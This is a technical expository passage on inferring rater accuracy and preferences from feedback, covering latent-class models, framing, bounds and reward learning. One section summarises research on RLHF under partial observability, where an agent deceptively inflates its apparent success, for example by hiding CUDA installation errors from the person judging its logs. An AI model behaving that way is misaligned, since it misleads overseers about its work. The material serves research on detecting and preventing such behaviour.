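Suppose that two raters mark the same large set of answers as correct or incorrect. Each passes 62% of the answers, and the two agree on 68% of them. Nobody knows which answers are really correct. Assume, though, that each rater is right with the same probability a, whether or not the answer is correct, and that their errors are *conditionally independent*. This means that for answers of the same true kind, knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help to predict the other's. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

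a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68

This has two solutions, 80% and 20%. If the raters are right 80% of the time, correcting the observed 62% for their error rates gives a true share of correct answers of 70%. If they are right 20% of the time, the true share is 30%. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" turns one solution into the other, so, as with flipped comparisons, we can conclude that the true share is 70% only if we assume that the raters do better than chance.

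With a third rater, the accuracies no longer have to be equal. If raters i and j agree on a share sᵢⱼ of the answers, then

2sᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

and the three pairs give three equations for three accuracies. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

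so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3, although nobody has checked a single answer.

Real raters often have different true-positive and true-negative rates. In 1979, Dawid and Skene set out a model that allows for this, to estimate the error rates of clinicians who had assessed the same patients. Three yes/no raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data provide seven free numbers, which matches the seven unknowns (the true share and two rates for each rater). Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns, which is why the first example also had to assume equal and symmetric accuracy.

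Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Bayesian Pyramids* (2021) restates a condition that does, from a theorem Kruskal published in 1977. Each rater has one list of report probabilities for every true category. The rater's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number k such that, in any k of these lists, none is a weighted combination of the others. With three conditionally independent raters and r true categories, the solution is unique if the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2. When the categories are correct and incorrect, r is 2, so this condition requires a sum of 6. A yes/no rater has rank 2 if their reports depend at all on the truth and rank 1 if they are at chance level, so three raters are enough if none is at chance level.

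Distinguishing more kinds of answer requires raters who use more grades. If answers can be bad, acceptable or excellent, the raters' ranks must add up to at least 8. Three yes/no raters reach only 6, while three raters who each use three grades can reach 9. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) cites Kruskal's observation that tables from only two raters have no unique explanation, so rating more answers doesn't make up for a missing third rater.

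Kruskal's proof does not show how to compute the solution, and *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) notes that modern methods often work by repeated approximation. Dawid and Skene's procedure can start from a majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates as if the majority were right, uses those rates to give better raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The solution is still unique only up to swapping the labels. Knowing that one particular rater does better than chance settles this, because the pattern of agreement then shows which others do too.

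The results depend heavily on independence. Suppose that the second of the original two raters copies the first on a fifth of the answers and judges the rest alone. The equation becomes

0.2 + 0.8(a² + (1 − a)²) = 0.68

which gives an accuracy of about 72% and a true share of about 77%. The observed figures are the same as before, so they can't show whether any copying took place. An analyst who allows for any amount of copying, but still assumes better-than-chance raters, can conclude only that the true share is between 70% and 100%.

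This assumption is harder to defend when the feedback comes from automated judges. Language models learn from overlapping text, and developers often train them on similar preference data or on one another's outputs. Judges that have learned the same misconception tend to misjudge the same answers.

Shared errors can also make the method estimate the wrong category. Suppose 70% of answers look correct but only 50% are, and three judges each recognise whether an answer *looks* correct with 90% accuracy, making independent errors about that. Dawid and Skene's model then fits perfectly, with a "true" share of 70% and three judges who are 90% accurate, but these estimates describe looking correct, and nothing in the verdicts distinguishes this from being correct. A fourth judge would supply 15 free numbers for nine unknowns, and the surplus could expose some kinds of dependence, such as two judges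 who agree suspiciously often. It would not help here, because the judges' errors about whether an answer looks correct are independent.

### Changing how the question is put

People's answers also depend on how someone asks, and varying this deliberately can separate some of the distortion from the preference. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. In their example, 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. They call the default a *frame*, a feature of the situation that can change what people choose without changing which option they prefer. Four assumptions link the two sets of choices:

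- What a customer prefers does not depend on the frame.
- Which frame a customer sees has nothing to do with how they would choose, as when the company assigns frames at random.
- Customers who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- If the frame sways people at all, it sways everyone in the same direction.

The 40% who give permission under opt-in go against the default. By the last assumption, they would also give permission under opt-out, so they choose consistently and prefer to share their data. Likewise, the 35% who refuse under opt-out prefer privacy. The consistent customers therefore make up 75% of the total, and 40/75 of them, or 53%, prefer sharing. This figure is point-identified, even though each customer chooses only once and nobody can tell exactly who is consistent.

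The remaining 25% follow whatever default they see, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices. Across all customers, the share who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. Without the last assumption, some customers may choose to share only when sharing is not the default. The share who prefer sharing could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and even the figure for consistent customers becomes a range, from 53% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that, in this case, a majority may prefer one option even though a majority picks the other under every frame.

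A common alternative is to randomise the frames and pool the responses. That would give 52.5% here, which is correct only if exactly half of the swayed customers prefer sharing. *The Analysis of Survey Data with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2019) shows that the pooled figure generally doesn't measure anything useful. The same caution applies to showing raters two answers in both orders and averaging the results.

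Extending the consistent group's preferences to everyone requires that the two groups want the same things, perhaps after adjusting for observable differences such as age. Goldin and Reck found a counterexample in data on workplace pensions. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were also much more likely to prefer enrolment, so an estimate based only on the consistent employees would have understated how many people wanted to enrol.

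None of this detects a bias that acts the same way under every frame. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their third assumption fails when people make the same mistake each time. Their method would count a rater who always favours the longer answer as consistent.

### Instruments and negative controls

An *instrument* changes how much a distortion affects people's reports without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck suggest time pressure, since hurried people may rely more on how a choice is framed. For example, a developer could randomly give some raters 20 seconds and others two minutes to compare two answers, and also randomise which answer comes first.

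| Time allowed | Pick A when A is first | Pick A when A is second | Consistently A | Consistently B | Swayed by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Two minutes | 64% | 52% | 52% | 36% | 12% |

If extra time makes nobody more susceptible to the order, it frees 8% of raters from its influence. This group consists of 2% who prefer A and 6% who prefer B, so a quarter of them prefer A. The instrument identifies this group's preferences, which we couldn't learn from either set of raters alone. The 12% who remain swayed could still prefer either answer, so the share of all raters who prefer A is between 52% and 64%. If those 12% have the same preferences as the raters whom the extra time freed, the share is 55%.

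The *exclusion assumption* is that time affects raters' choices only by changing how susceptible they are to the order of A and B. It fails if two minutes also lets raters find a factual error in A that hurried raters miss whether A comes first or second. Some of the extra votes for B would then come from better reading, but the calculation would count them all as coming from people who had previously followed the order.

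A *negative control* is a question whose true answer the suspected source of bias cannot affect, so any effect it has on the reports must be distortion. For example, a developer who suspects that length impresses raters could place the same sentence in a long answer and a short one, and ask different raters how accurate that sentence is. If the sentence scores 6 points higher in the long answer, length is probably distorting the ratings. The exclusion assumption is that the surrounding text does not change how accurate the sentence is. That could fail if the long answer defines a term that the sentence uses.

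Removing a bias requires a stronger assumption than detecting it in this way. If length inflates ratings of one sentence by 6 points and long answers score 10 points higher overall, subtracting the 6 leaves a real advantage of 4 only if length inflates ratings of whole answers by the same amount. If it inflates them by 12 points, the long answers are 2 points worse.

### Modelling what the evaluator can see

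Evaluators also make mistakes because they see only part of what an AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an agent that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The person compares logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but each log gets the value that the person *expects* the work behind it to have. If B(s|o) is the probability that the person gives to a sequence of events s after seeing log o, and G(s) is the *return*, or total reward, of that sequence, then

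perceived value of log o = the sum over s of B(s|o) × G(s)

Ordinary RLHF ignores this step and rewards the agent for producing logs that look good. Lang and colleagues study the result, assuming that a given sequence of events always produces the same log. They prove that if the policy this training favours is not truly optimal, and the best policy is not also favoured, then the favoured policy must do at least one of two things compared with the best policy. It must make the person overestimate its work more (*deceptive inflation*) or sacrifice real value to stop the person underestimating its work (*overjustification*).

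Designers who know the person's beliefs can try to work backwards from perceived values to returns. Unlimited comparisons determine the perceived value of every log, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines G, up to a constant, exactly when no return function other than zero meets both of these conditions:

- Its average is zero under the person's beliefs for every log, so adding it to G changes no comparison.
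- Some assignment of rewards to individual states produces it.

Any function that meets both conditions is part of what they call the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best.

In one example, the agent has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards, and can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used this command. The person's comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. A reward function can fit the feedback perfectly while assigning a very high value to succeeding with the command and a correspondingly low value to succeeding without it. A system that adopted this function would hide errors even with a correct model of the person's beliefs.

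In a second example, the agent installs another package, NumPy, which by default prints nothing when the installation succeeds. An empty log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent skipped it. Given the person's beliefs, the returns could also change here without affecting any comparison, but no set of rewards for individual states would produce that change. The feedback therefore determines the return function, even though the person can't tell from an empty log what happened.

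Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF led to a suboptimal policy every time, while accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three. Ambiguity remained in the fourth version and in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

A designer will never know someone's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. But the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose success is worth 5 more than failure, and the person thinks success is 90% likely after one log and 50% likely after another. The perceived values then differ by 0.4 × 5 = 2. A designer who thinks the probabilities differ by 39 points instead of 40 infers that success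 is worth 2/0.39, or about 5.1, more than failure. If the person's probabilities are 90% and 85%, the perceived values differ by only 0.25, and the same one-point error, assuming 4 points instead of 5, leads the designer to infer a difference of 0.25/0.04 = 6.25.

But people rarely assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of *features*, such as how simple a piece of code is. The person gives each feature a weight. To score an item, they multiply each weight by how strongly they believe the feature is present, then add up the results. If the designers know what the person believes about each item, they can solve for the weights.

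In one of their examples, a reviewer judges blocks of code by four features. The table shows what the reviewer believes about each block.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block 4 contains a security vulnerability that the reviewer has missed. If the reviewer scores only the first four blocks, the weight on vulnerabilities could be anything, because the reviewer never thinks they have seen one. A system could infer that vulnerabilities are desirable. Adding a score for block 5, where the reviewer notices the vulnerability, determines the weight. If block 5 scores −3 and block 4 scores 2, a vulnerability lowers the score by 5 points. The designers can then work out that block 4's true value is −3, even though the reviewer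 still scores it 2.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the return function if the true features of every possible item are a weighted combination of the features that the reviewer believes are present in the items they score. The reviewer can misjudge some items, but the designers have to know when the reviewer is mistaken. If the designers had only the first four blocks and wrongly assumed that the reviewer had noticed the vulnerability in block 4, they would conclude that vulnerabilities do no harm.

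Lang and Forré relax this requirement with *covering* models, which can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model of the person allows. If a covering model also leaves no ambiguity, designers can use it to infer the correct returns without knowing the correct model. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, so it may require more varied feedback.

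Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may be rich enough to express the features people care about. This remains a proposal, and the covering models would have to capture the person's mistaken beliefs as well as the true features. The approach also risks being circular. Lang and Forré note that a model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but specifying how much goodness each item contains would require already knowing the objective. The approach helps only when people's beliefs are easier to determine than their values.

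### Raters who want different things

So far, each rater's reports have reflected one objective. Raters who disagree may want different things, and the totals alone can't show whether they do. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate three quantities for a pair of answers: the average direction of preference, lasting disagreement between raters, and the share of responses that favour neither answer. They prove that anonymous choices between two answers determine only the average direction. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone answers at random, that half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or that nobody has a preference and the form forces them to choose.

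Asking the same people twice separates the first two cases. If 62% of choices favour A, two different raters disagree 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47%, of the time. If individual raters also contradict themselves 47% of the time, there are no stable differences between them. If they contradict themselves only 20% of the time, much of the disagreement comes from stable differences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates is exactly half the variance in raters' average answers, where each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as −1. The link they assume is that a rater's two answers are independent once the rater's stable tendencies are accounted for. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it would make the differences look more stable than they are.

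Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that these raters pick either option with equal probability when forced to choose, and note that any other rule makes matters worse. Suppose that 24% of the survey's raters have no preference and all choose A because it is longer. Then 62% report A, but only 38% prefer it, the same share as prefer B.

We can know that lasting differences exist without knowing what each group wants. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) examines whether feedback can reveal the mix of preferences in a population when each person contributes one choice. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, with weights that vary between people.

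When people choose between two answers, their choices don't identify the mix of preferences among them. If half of the people like length and the other half dislike it equally strongly, every comparison splits 50–50, however strong those preferences are.

Offering a third answer breaks this tie. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths −1, 0 and 1, and each person's weight on length is either 2 or −2. In the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to e raised to its reward.

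| Population | Choose short | Choose medium | Choose long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like length, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medium answer is almost nobody's favourite in the divided population, so its small share of choices reveals the division. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem to show that one choice per person among three or more answers identifies the entire mix of preferences if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem requires that extreme weights are not too common, that the answers' features vary freely over some range around zero, and that the answers a person sees do not depend on that person's preferences. The last condition fails if people choose their own prompts, as chatbot users do.

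Another option is to collect many comparisons from each person. If these are varied enough to cover every feature, they determine that person's weights without using anyone else's comparisons. The number of comparisons must grow with the number of features, so this is impractical for detailed reward models.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, either between two phrases or among three. When the method learned from three-way choices, it predicted the preferences of each opposed personality with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for two-way choices. For the third personality, three-way choices gave slightly lower accuracy, at 63% compared with 65%. Models that knew each user's personality reached 71–77%, so the extra option closed only a small part of the gap.

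Ignoring differences between raters can distort even the estimate of their average preference. Suppose half of the raters strongly prefer A, with a reward gap of 4, and the other half slightly prefer B, with a gap of 1. The average gap is 1.5 in favour of A. The first half choose A 98% of the time and the second half 27%, so A is chosen about 63% of the time overall. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pooled choices estimates a gap of only 0.5. *The Sign Estimator* describes this as a general problem with treating all raters as one, because weak preferences get too much influence and strong ones too little.

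Knowing the exact mix of rater preferences would not determine which of them belong in the intended objective. For example, we could know that 30% of raters put a positive weight on length without knowing whether they value detail or merely find long answers impressive.

### When the link from reward to choice is unknown

The three-way calculation also depends on people choosing according to the assumed formula. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, asks what remains identifiable if nobody knows the formula. The probability of preferring one answer to another must still depend only on the difference between their rewards, and a larger difference can't make the better answer less likely to be preferred. The *link function* from differences to probabilities can otherwise have any shape.

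Even when the link is unknown, comparisons among three answers show the relative sizes of the gaps between them, not just their ranking. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. If the link is strictly increasing, the first two gaps must be equal, and the gap between A and C is their sum. So 80% corresponds to twice the gap that 70% does. These raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts 84% for A against C, but the relative gaps are still identifiable.

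Kallus proves this in general. Any other set of gaps that fits the choices must be an increasing function of the true gaps. The transformed gaps must still add up, and an increasing function that preserves addition can only multiply everything by a constant. The proof needs at least three possible answers and comparisons varied enough for gaps of many sizes to combine.

The scale of the rewards stays unknown, as does a separate constant for each prompt. Neither matters for Kallus's target, the policy that earns the most reward while staying within a fixed distance of the original model. The scale does matter in standard RLHF, which penalizes distance at a fixed rate instead of capping it. Kallus also assumes the target is among the policies the training method can represent.

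In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible actions, a standard method that assumes the Bradley-Terry formula did well when the formula was correct, but it did worse the further the true link departed from the formula. Kallus's strongest method, which estimates the link during training, performed best throughout.

This protects against a wrong assumption about how sharply people respond to differences in reward, but not against raters who respond to the wrong thing. If every rater adds a bonus for length before comparing two answers, their choices depend only on differences in the sum of reward and bonus, as the model requires. The method then identifies that sum and recovers the policy that maximises it.

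## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when no single answer follows

Exact assumptions, such as known error rates or independent errors, give exact answers. A designer who doubts them can often defend something weaker, for example that a judge recognises *at least* 90% of correct answers. The weaker assumption usually gives a range of possible answers, and the designer still has to decide what to do.

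### A panel of language models with related errors

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies panels of language models that label the same items, for example as toxic or not. The quantity of interest, θ, is the share of items that really are toxic. The paper allows any dependence among the models' errors.

The votes across all items are a mixture:

distribution of votes = θ × (distribution for toxic items) + (1 − θ) × (distribution for non-toxic items)

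If both distributions on the right equal the observed one, the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. The votes would then be unrelated to toxicity, and we can't rule this out from the votes alone, even if a hundred models agree on every item. Chen and colleagues prove that if a method for computing 95% confidence intervals is valid in all such cases, it must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

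θ stays completely open under several versions of the assumption that toxic items get at least as many "toxic" votes as other items, because "at least as many" allows equally many. Requiring strictly more votes barely helps, since the difference could be tiny, but requiring a stated minimum difference does help. In the survey where 62% of raters report preferring answer A, suppose that raters who truly prefer A report it at least 72% of the time, and that those who prefer B report A at most 52% of the time. Then θ is between 21% and 86%.

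### Lower limits on a judge's accuracy

That range comes from a general formula. Let w be the observed share of positive reports, and suppose that the true-positive rate is at least a and the true-negative rate at least b. As before,

w = θ × (true-positive rate) + (1 − θ) × (1 − true-negative rate)

The second term can't be negative, so w is at least aθ, which means that θ is at most w/a. For the other end, the true-positive rate can't exceed 1, and 1 minus the true-negative rate can't exceed 1 − b. So w is at most θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), which rearranges to θ ≥ (w + b − 1)/b. Together,

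max(0, (w + b − 1)/b) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, w/a)

With w = 0.62, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, θ is between 46% and 69%. Treating a and b as exact gave 53%. Raters who prefer A always report A at the lower end of the range, and raters who prefer B always report B at the upper end.

The range includes 50%, so it doesn't show which answer most people prefer. Raising b above 0.76 would settle this by moving the lower end past 50%, whereas raising a affects only the upper end. The developer should therefore find out how often people who prefer B are swayed towards A.

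For yes-or-no reports, no value in the interval can be excluded without further information, but graded scores can narrow the interval. Chen and colleagues simulate a model that answers five versions of each question, with a true share of 65% and both limits set at 0.7. The formula, which uses only the average score, gives a range of 38% to 81%. Using the whole distribution of scores narrows the range to 48% to 78%. For example, 81% of the items cannot be positive, because even the 81% with the highest scores average only 0.68, which is below the limit.

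### The toxicity data

Chen and colleagues apply the formula to 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled as toxic or not. Experts judged 65% of the responses to be toxic. The table uses each model's measured rates as the lower limits.

| Labels used | Share labelled toxic | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 80% | 87% | 50% to 71% |
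| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 66% | 85% | 39% to 73% |
| Claude-2 | 27% | 35% | 86% | 16% to 79% |
| Average of the three | 44% | 60% | 86% | 35% to 73% |

The true share must lie in all three models' ranges. GPT-4's range is inside the other two, so the weaker models don't narrow it further. Storing only the number of votes for each response nearly doubles the width, as the last row shows. For another 28,194 responses, only these counts were available, and the range was 55% to 100%.

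All the ranges for the 1,000 responses contain the true share, 65%, but this is mainly a check on the method, since anyone with expert labels for every response already knows that share. Allowing for sampling error in the measured rates widens the best range to between 47% and 74%. In ordinary use, the limits would come from other responses that experts had labelled, and those limits would also have to hold for the new responses.

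The same data show that assuming independent errors can be badly wrong. If errors were independent, all three models would miss the same toxic response about 4.5% of the time, but they did so 14.2% of the time. They also all wrongly flagged 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, when independence predicts 0.3%. Fitting Dawid and Skene's model to the published shares of each voting pattern gives an estimated true share of about 51%, and implies that GPT-4 catches 97% of toxic responses instead of 80%. The fitted model reproduces the votes exactly, so an analyst without expert labels would have had no sign that these estimates were wrong.

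### Limits that reduce noise

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on a judge's error rates for a different purpose. It estimates how often a language model fails, using a small sample labeled by both humans and the judge and a much larger set labeled only by the judge. The human labels are enough to identify the failure rate, but the estimate is noisy when there are few human labels.

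Their method finds the failure rate and the two judge rates that make all the labels most probable, while keeping each judge rate within an interval. The intervals come from the human-labelled sample and are deliberately narrow, each with a 75% probability of containing the true rate. This gives a single estimate with less noise but some bias.

More data does not remove this bias if the limits are wrong. Shen and colleagues prove this for an analyst who fixes both judge rates at slightly incorrect values. The size of the bias depends on how common failures are. Suppose 5% of answers fail, and the judge flags 90% of failures (its true-positive rate) and passes 70% of good answers (its true-negative rate). If judge labels are plentiful, overstating the true-negative rate by 1 percentage point raises the estimated failure rate by about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the true failure rate. The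 same mistake in the true-positive rate changes the estimate by less than 0.1 points.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that let the judge's rates vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Lower error is useful for comparing versions of a model from week to week. To show that failures are below a safety threshold, a developer would do better with a range of failure rates that allows for every defensible error rate.

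### Choices among options nobody has offered together

Ranges also appear when a developer wants to predict choices from a new set of options. Suppose that raters choose a short answer over a long one half the time, and the developer adds a second long answer that everyone likes exactly as much as the first. If all the raters are indifferent and choose at random, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half of them firmly prefer the short answer and the rest firmly prefer the long ones, the short answer still gets half. Both populations fit the original choices, and so do mixtures of the two, so the short answer's share could be anything from a third to a half.

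Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, find the two ends of such ranges by searching over every mix of preferences that would produce the observed choices. They also show how to measure the sampling error in each end. In this example, the developer could narrow the range to a single value by showing raters all three answers, but a streaming service, for example, can't observe how viewers choose among films it has not yet licensed.

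### Rosenbaum's measure of hidden bias

Sensitivity analysis can also show how far an assumption can fail before a conclusion no longer holds. In an early example, a 1959 paper, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how closely a hidden factor would have to be linked to smoking to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer if smoking did not cause the disease.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum later expressed the strength of such hidden bias as a single number, Γ. Suppose a developer wants to learn from usage logs whether citing sources raises an answer's ratings. The developer pairs answers of similar length and topic, one with sources and one without, and the answer with sources has the higher rating in 62 of 100 pairs. If sources made no difference and were assigned at random within each pair, a result at least this strong would occur about 1% of the time.

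But the two answers may differ in ways the logs don't record. For example, answers to easier questions may be more likely to cite sources. Γ limits how much such differences can matter. Within any pair, the odds that a particular answer is the one with sources lie between 1/Γ and Γ. When Γ is 1, each answer is equally likely to be the one with sources. When Γ is larger, the answer with sources could have the higher rating with probability up to Γ/(1 + Γ), even if sources have no effect.

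At Γ = 1.1, hidden bias could raise the chance of 62 or more wins to about 3%, and at Γ = 1.2 to about 8%. The result fails the usual 5% standard at a Γ of roughly 1.14. With a million pairs and the same 62% win rate, it would fail at about 1.63, because 1.63/2.63 is 62%, and more data could not raise that limit.

A high threshold would be good evidence that sources raise ratings, but it would not show that users are right to be impressed. If sources that don't support the answer also raise its ratings, the effect is real and it corrupts the feedback.

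### Trading one assumption against another

Usually more than one assumption is doubtful. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start with a conclusion and look for the weakest combinations of assumptions that support it. The result is a breakdown point for one assumption and a curve for two, which they call the *breakdown frontier*. The conclusion holds on one side of the curve, and the evidence is inconclusive on the other.

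In the survey, for example, some raters may not have read the answers, and others may have read them but been swayed by length. Let c be the share of raters who pressed A without reading, because it came first. Let d be the share who read both answers, preferred B, and reported A because it was longer. If the raters who didn't read have the same preferences as the rest, then

0.62 = c + d + (1 − c)θ, which rearranges to θ = (0.62 − c − d)/(1 − c)

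Most raters truly prefer A as long as d is less than 0.12 − c/2. The frontier is therefore a straight line from d = 12% when c is zero to c = 24% when d is zero. These endpoints are the breakdown points from Horowitz and Manski's bounds, 12% for corrupted data and 24% for contaminated data.

The slope of the line means that one more percentage point of raters swayed by length weakens the conclusion as much as two more points of inattentive raters, because about half of the inattentive raters may have preferred A anyway. If 10% of raters didn't read the answers, the conclusion holds as long as fewer than 7% were swayed by length. For the stronger conclusion that at least 55% prefer A, the ends of the line move in to 7% swayed and about 16% inattentive.

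The data identify the frontier as a single curve, even though they only place θ within a range, so an analyst can estimate the frontier and allow for sampling error in the usual way. Masten and Poirier recommend reporting a cautious version that is likely to lie inside the true frontier. With only 100 raters, the line for a majority would shrink to about 4% and 8%.

They apply the method to data on former child soldiers in Uganda to ask how soldiering affected wages. The first assumption is that chance determined who became a soldier. The second is that people would hold the same rank in the wage distribution with or without the experience. The conclusions were fairly robust to failures of the second assumption when the first held exactly, but small departures from the first made them much more sensitive to both. Relaxing only the second assumption would therefore have made the results seem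 more robust than they were.

A frontier can't show which combination of errors occurred. The developer still has to judge whether 7% of raters might have been swayed by length, but that is easier to investigate than whether the raters were unbiased.

### When errors in the model of a person stay small

Inverse reinforcement learning raises the same issue, because the assumed model of the demonstrator is never exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward. They measure the model's error by its *divergence* from the real demonstrator, which is zero when both choose every action with the same probability.

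Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result. For any recorded demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a demonstrator within that limit whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the squared error between this demonstrator's true reward and the inferred one is more than half of the largest error possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

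Their second result is positive. If the demonstrator and the model both satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average divergence

where k measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore halves the guaranteed error. The condition requires, roughly, that an action that loses popularity as part of the reward grows never regains it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this fails, but also found that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with both simulated and real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

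The constant k matters a great deal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if someone picks the better of two options 98% of the time, the reward gap between the options is 3.9. If unmodelled slips lower that rate to 97%, the inferred gap falls to 3.5. When the options are evenly matched, the same change of 1 percentage point moves the inferred gap by only 0.04.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the error in a reward. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the parameters of two rewards. By this measure, multiplying a reward by 1,000 can produce a large error even though it doesn't change which policies are better. Two tiny rewards with opposite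 signs count as close together, even though they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Their earlier work, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treated two rewards as either equivalent or different, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones. They also drop Hong and colleagues' assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which real data usually violate.

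One of the mistakes they analyse is a wrong value for a parameter such as the discount factor. In the example of students who choose between studying and resting, studying brings an immediate reward a and a later payoff b, so its advantage over resting is a + γb. Suppose that a = −1 and b = 5, and that two students have discount factors of 0.90 and 0.88. The advantage of studying is then 3.5 for the first student and 3.4 for the second. An observer who thinks the second discount factor is 0.91 will infer that a = 12.5 and b = −10. This error of 0.03 reverses both signs, so the observer concludes that the students like studying and dislike the payoff.

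This example is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound. The students' choices determine a + 0.9b well, but they hardly change if a rises and b falls enough to keep this sum the same. For such changes, k is close to zero and the bound allows a very large error. A small mistake about the demonstrator causes only a small error in the parts of the reward that strongly affect the observed behaviour. For the other parts, a designer can repeat the inference with every plausible discount factor and treat all the resulting rewards as candidates.

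### Choosing the smallest worst loss

A system may have to act while several candidate rewards still fit the feedback. Most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were true, according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They propose instead choosing the option whose largest loss across the candidates is smallest. How loss is measured depends on the purpose, and for planning it is the regret.

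Suppose developers must choose one answer style for a chatbot, and the feedback is consistent with three possible rewards. Users may want speed, completeness or a clear main point. The table shows how much each style would achieve under each reward, with regret in brackets.

| Style | Speed | Completeness | Clear main point | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 (0) | 2 (8) | 6 (2) | 8 |
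| Detailed | 3 (7) | 10 (0) | 5 (3) | 7 |
| Summary, then detail | 7 (3) | 7 (3) | 8 (0) | 3 |

The third style has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is best under only one of the rewards. Developers who picked the "speed" reward arbitrarily would choose brief answers and risk a regret of 8.

Lazzati and Metelli use the smallest worst regret, here 3, to measure how *uninformative* the feedback is for the purpose. This measure can differ from the size of the identified set. Ruling out the "clear main point" reward would leave two candidates instead of three, but the smallest worst regret would still be 3. Ruling out the "completeness" reward would also leave two, but brief answers would then be the best choice, with a worst regret of 2. Evidence against the "completeness" reward is therefore more useful to the developers.

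In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, a learner estimates how strongly a simulated user, Alice, prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The true difference in value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the candidate rewards imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't tell which way of driving Alice prefers. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, as the estimate gives the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. Using an arbitrary candidate's value instead could give an error as large as 1.64.

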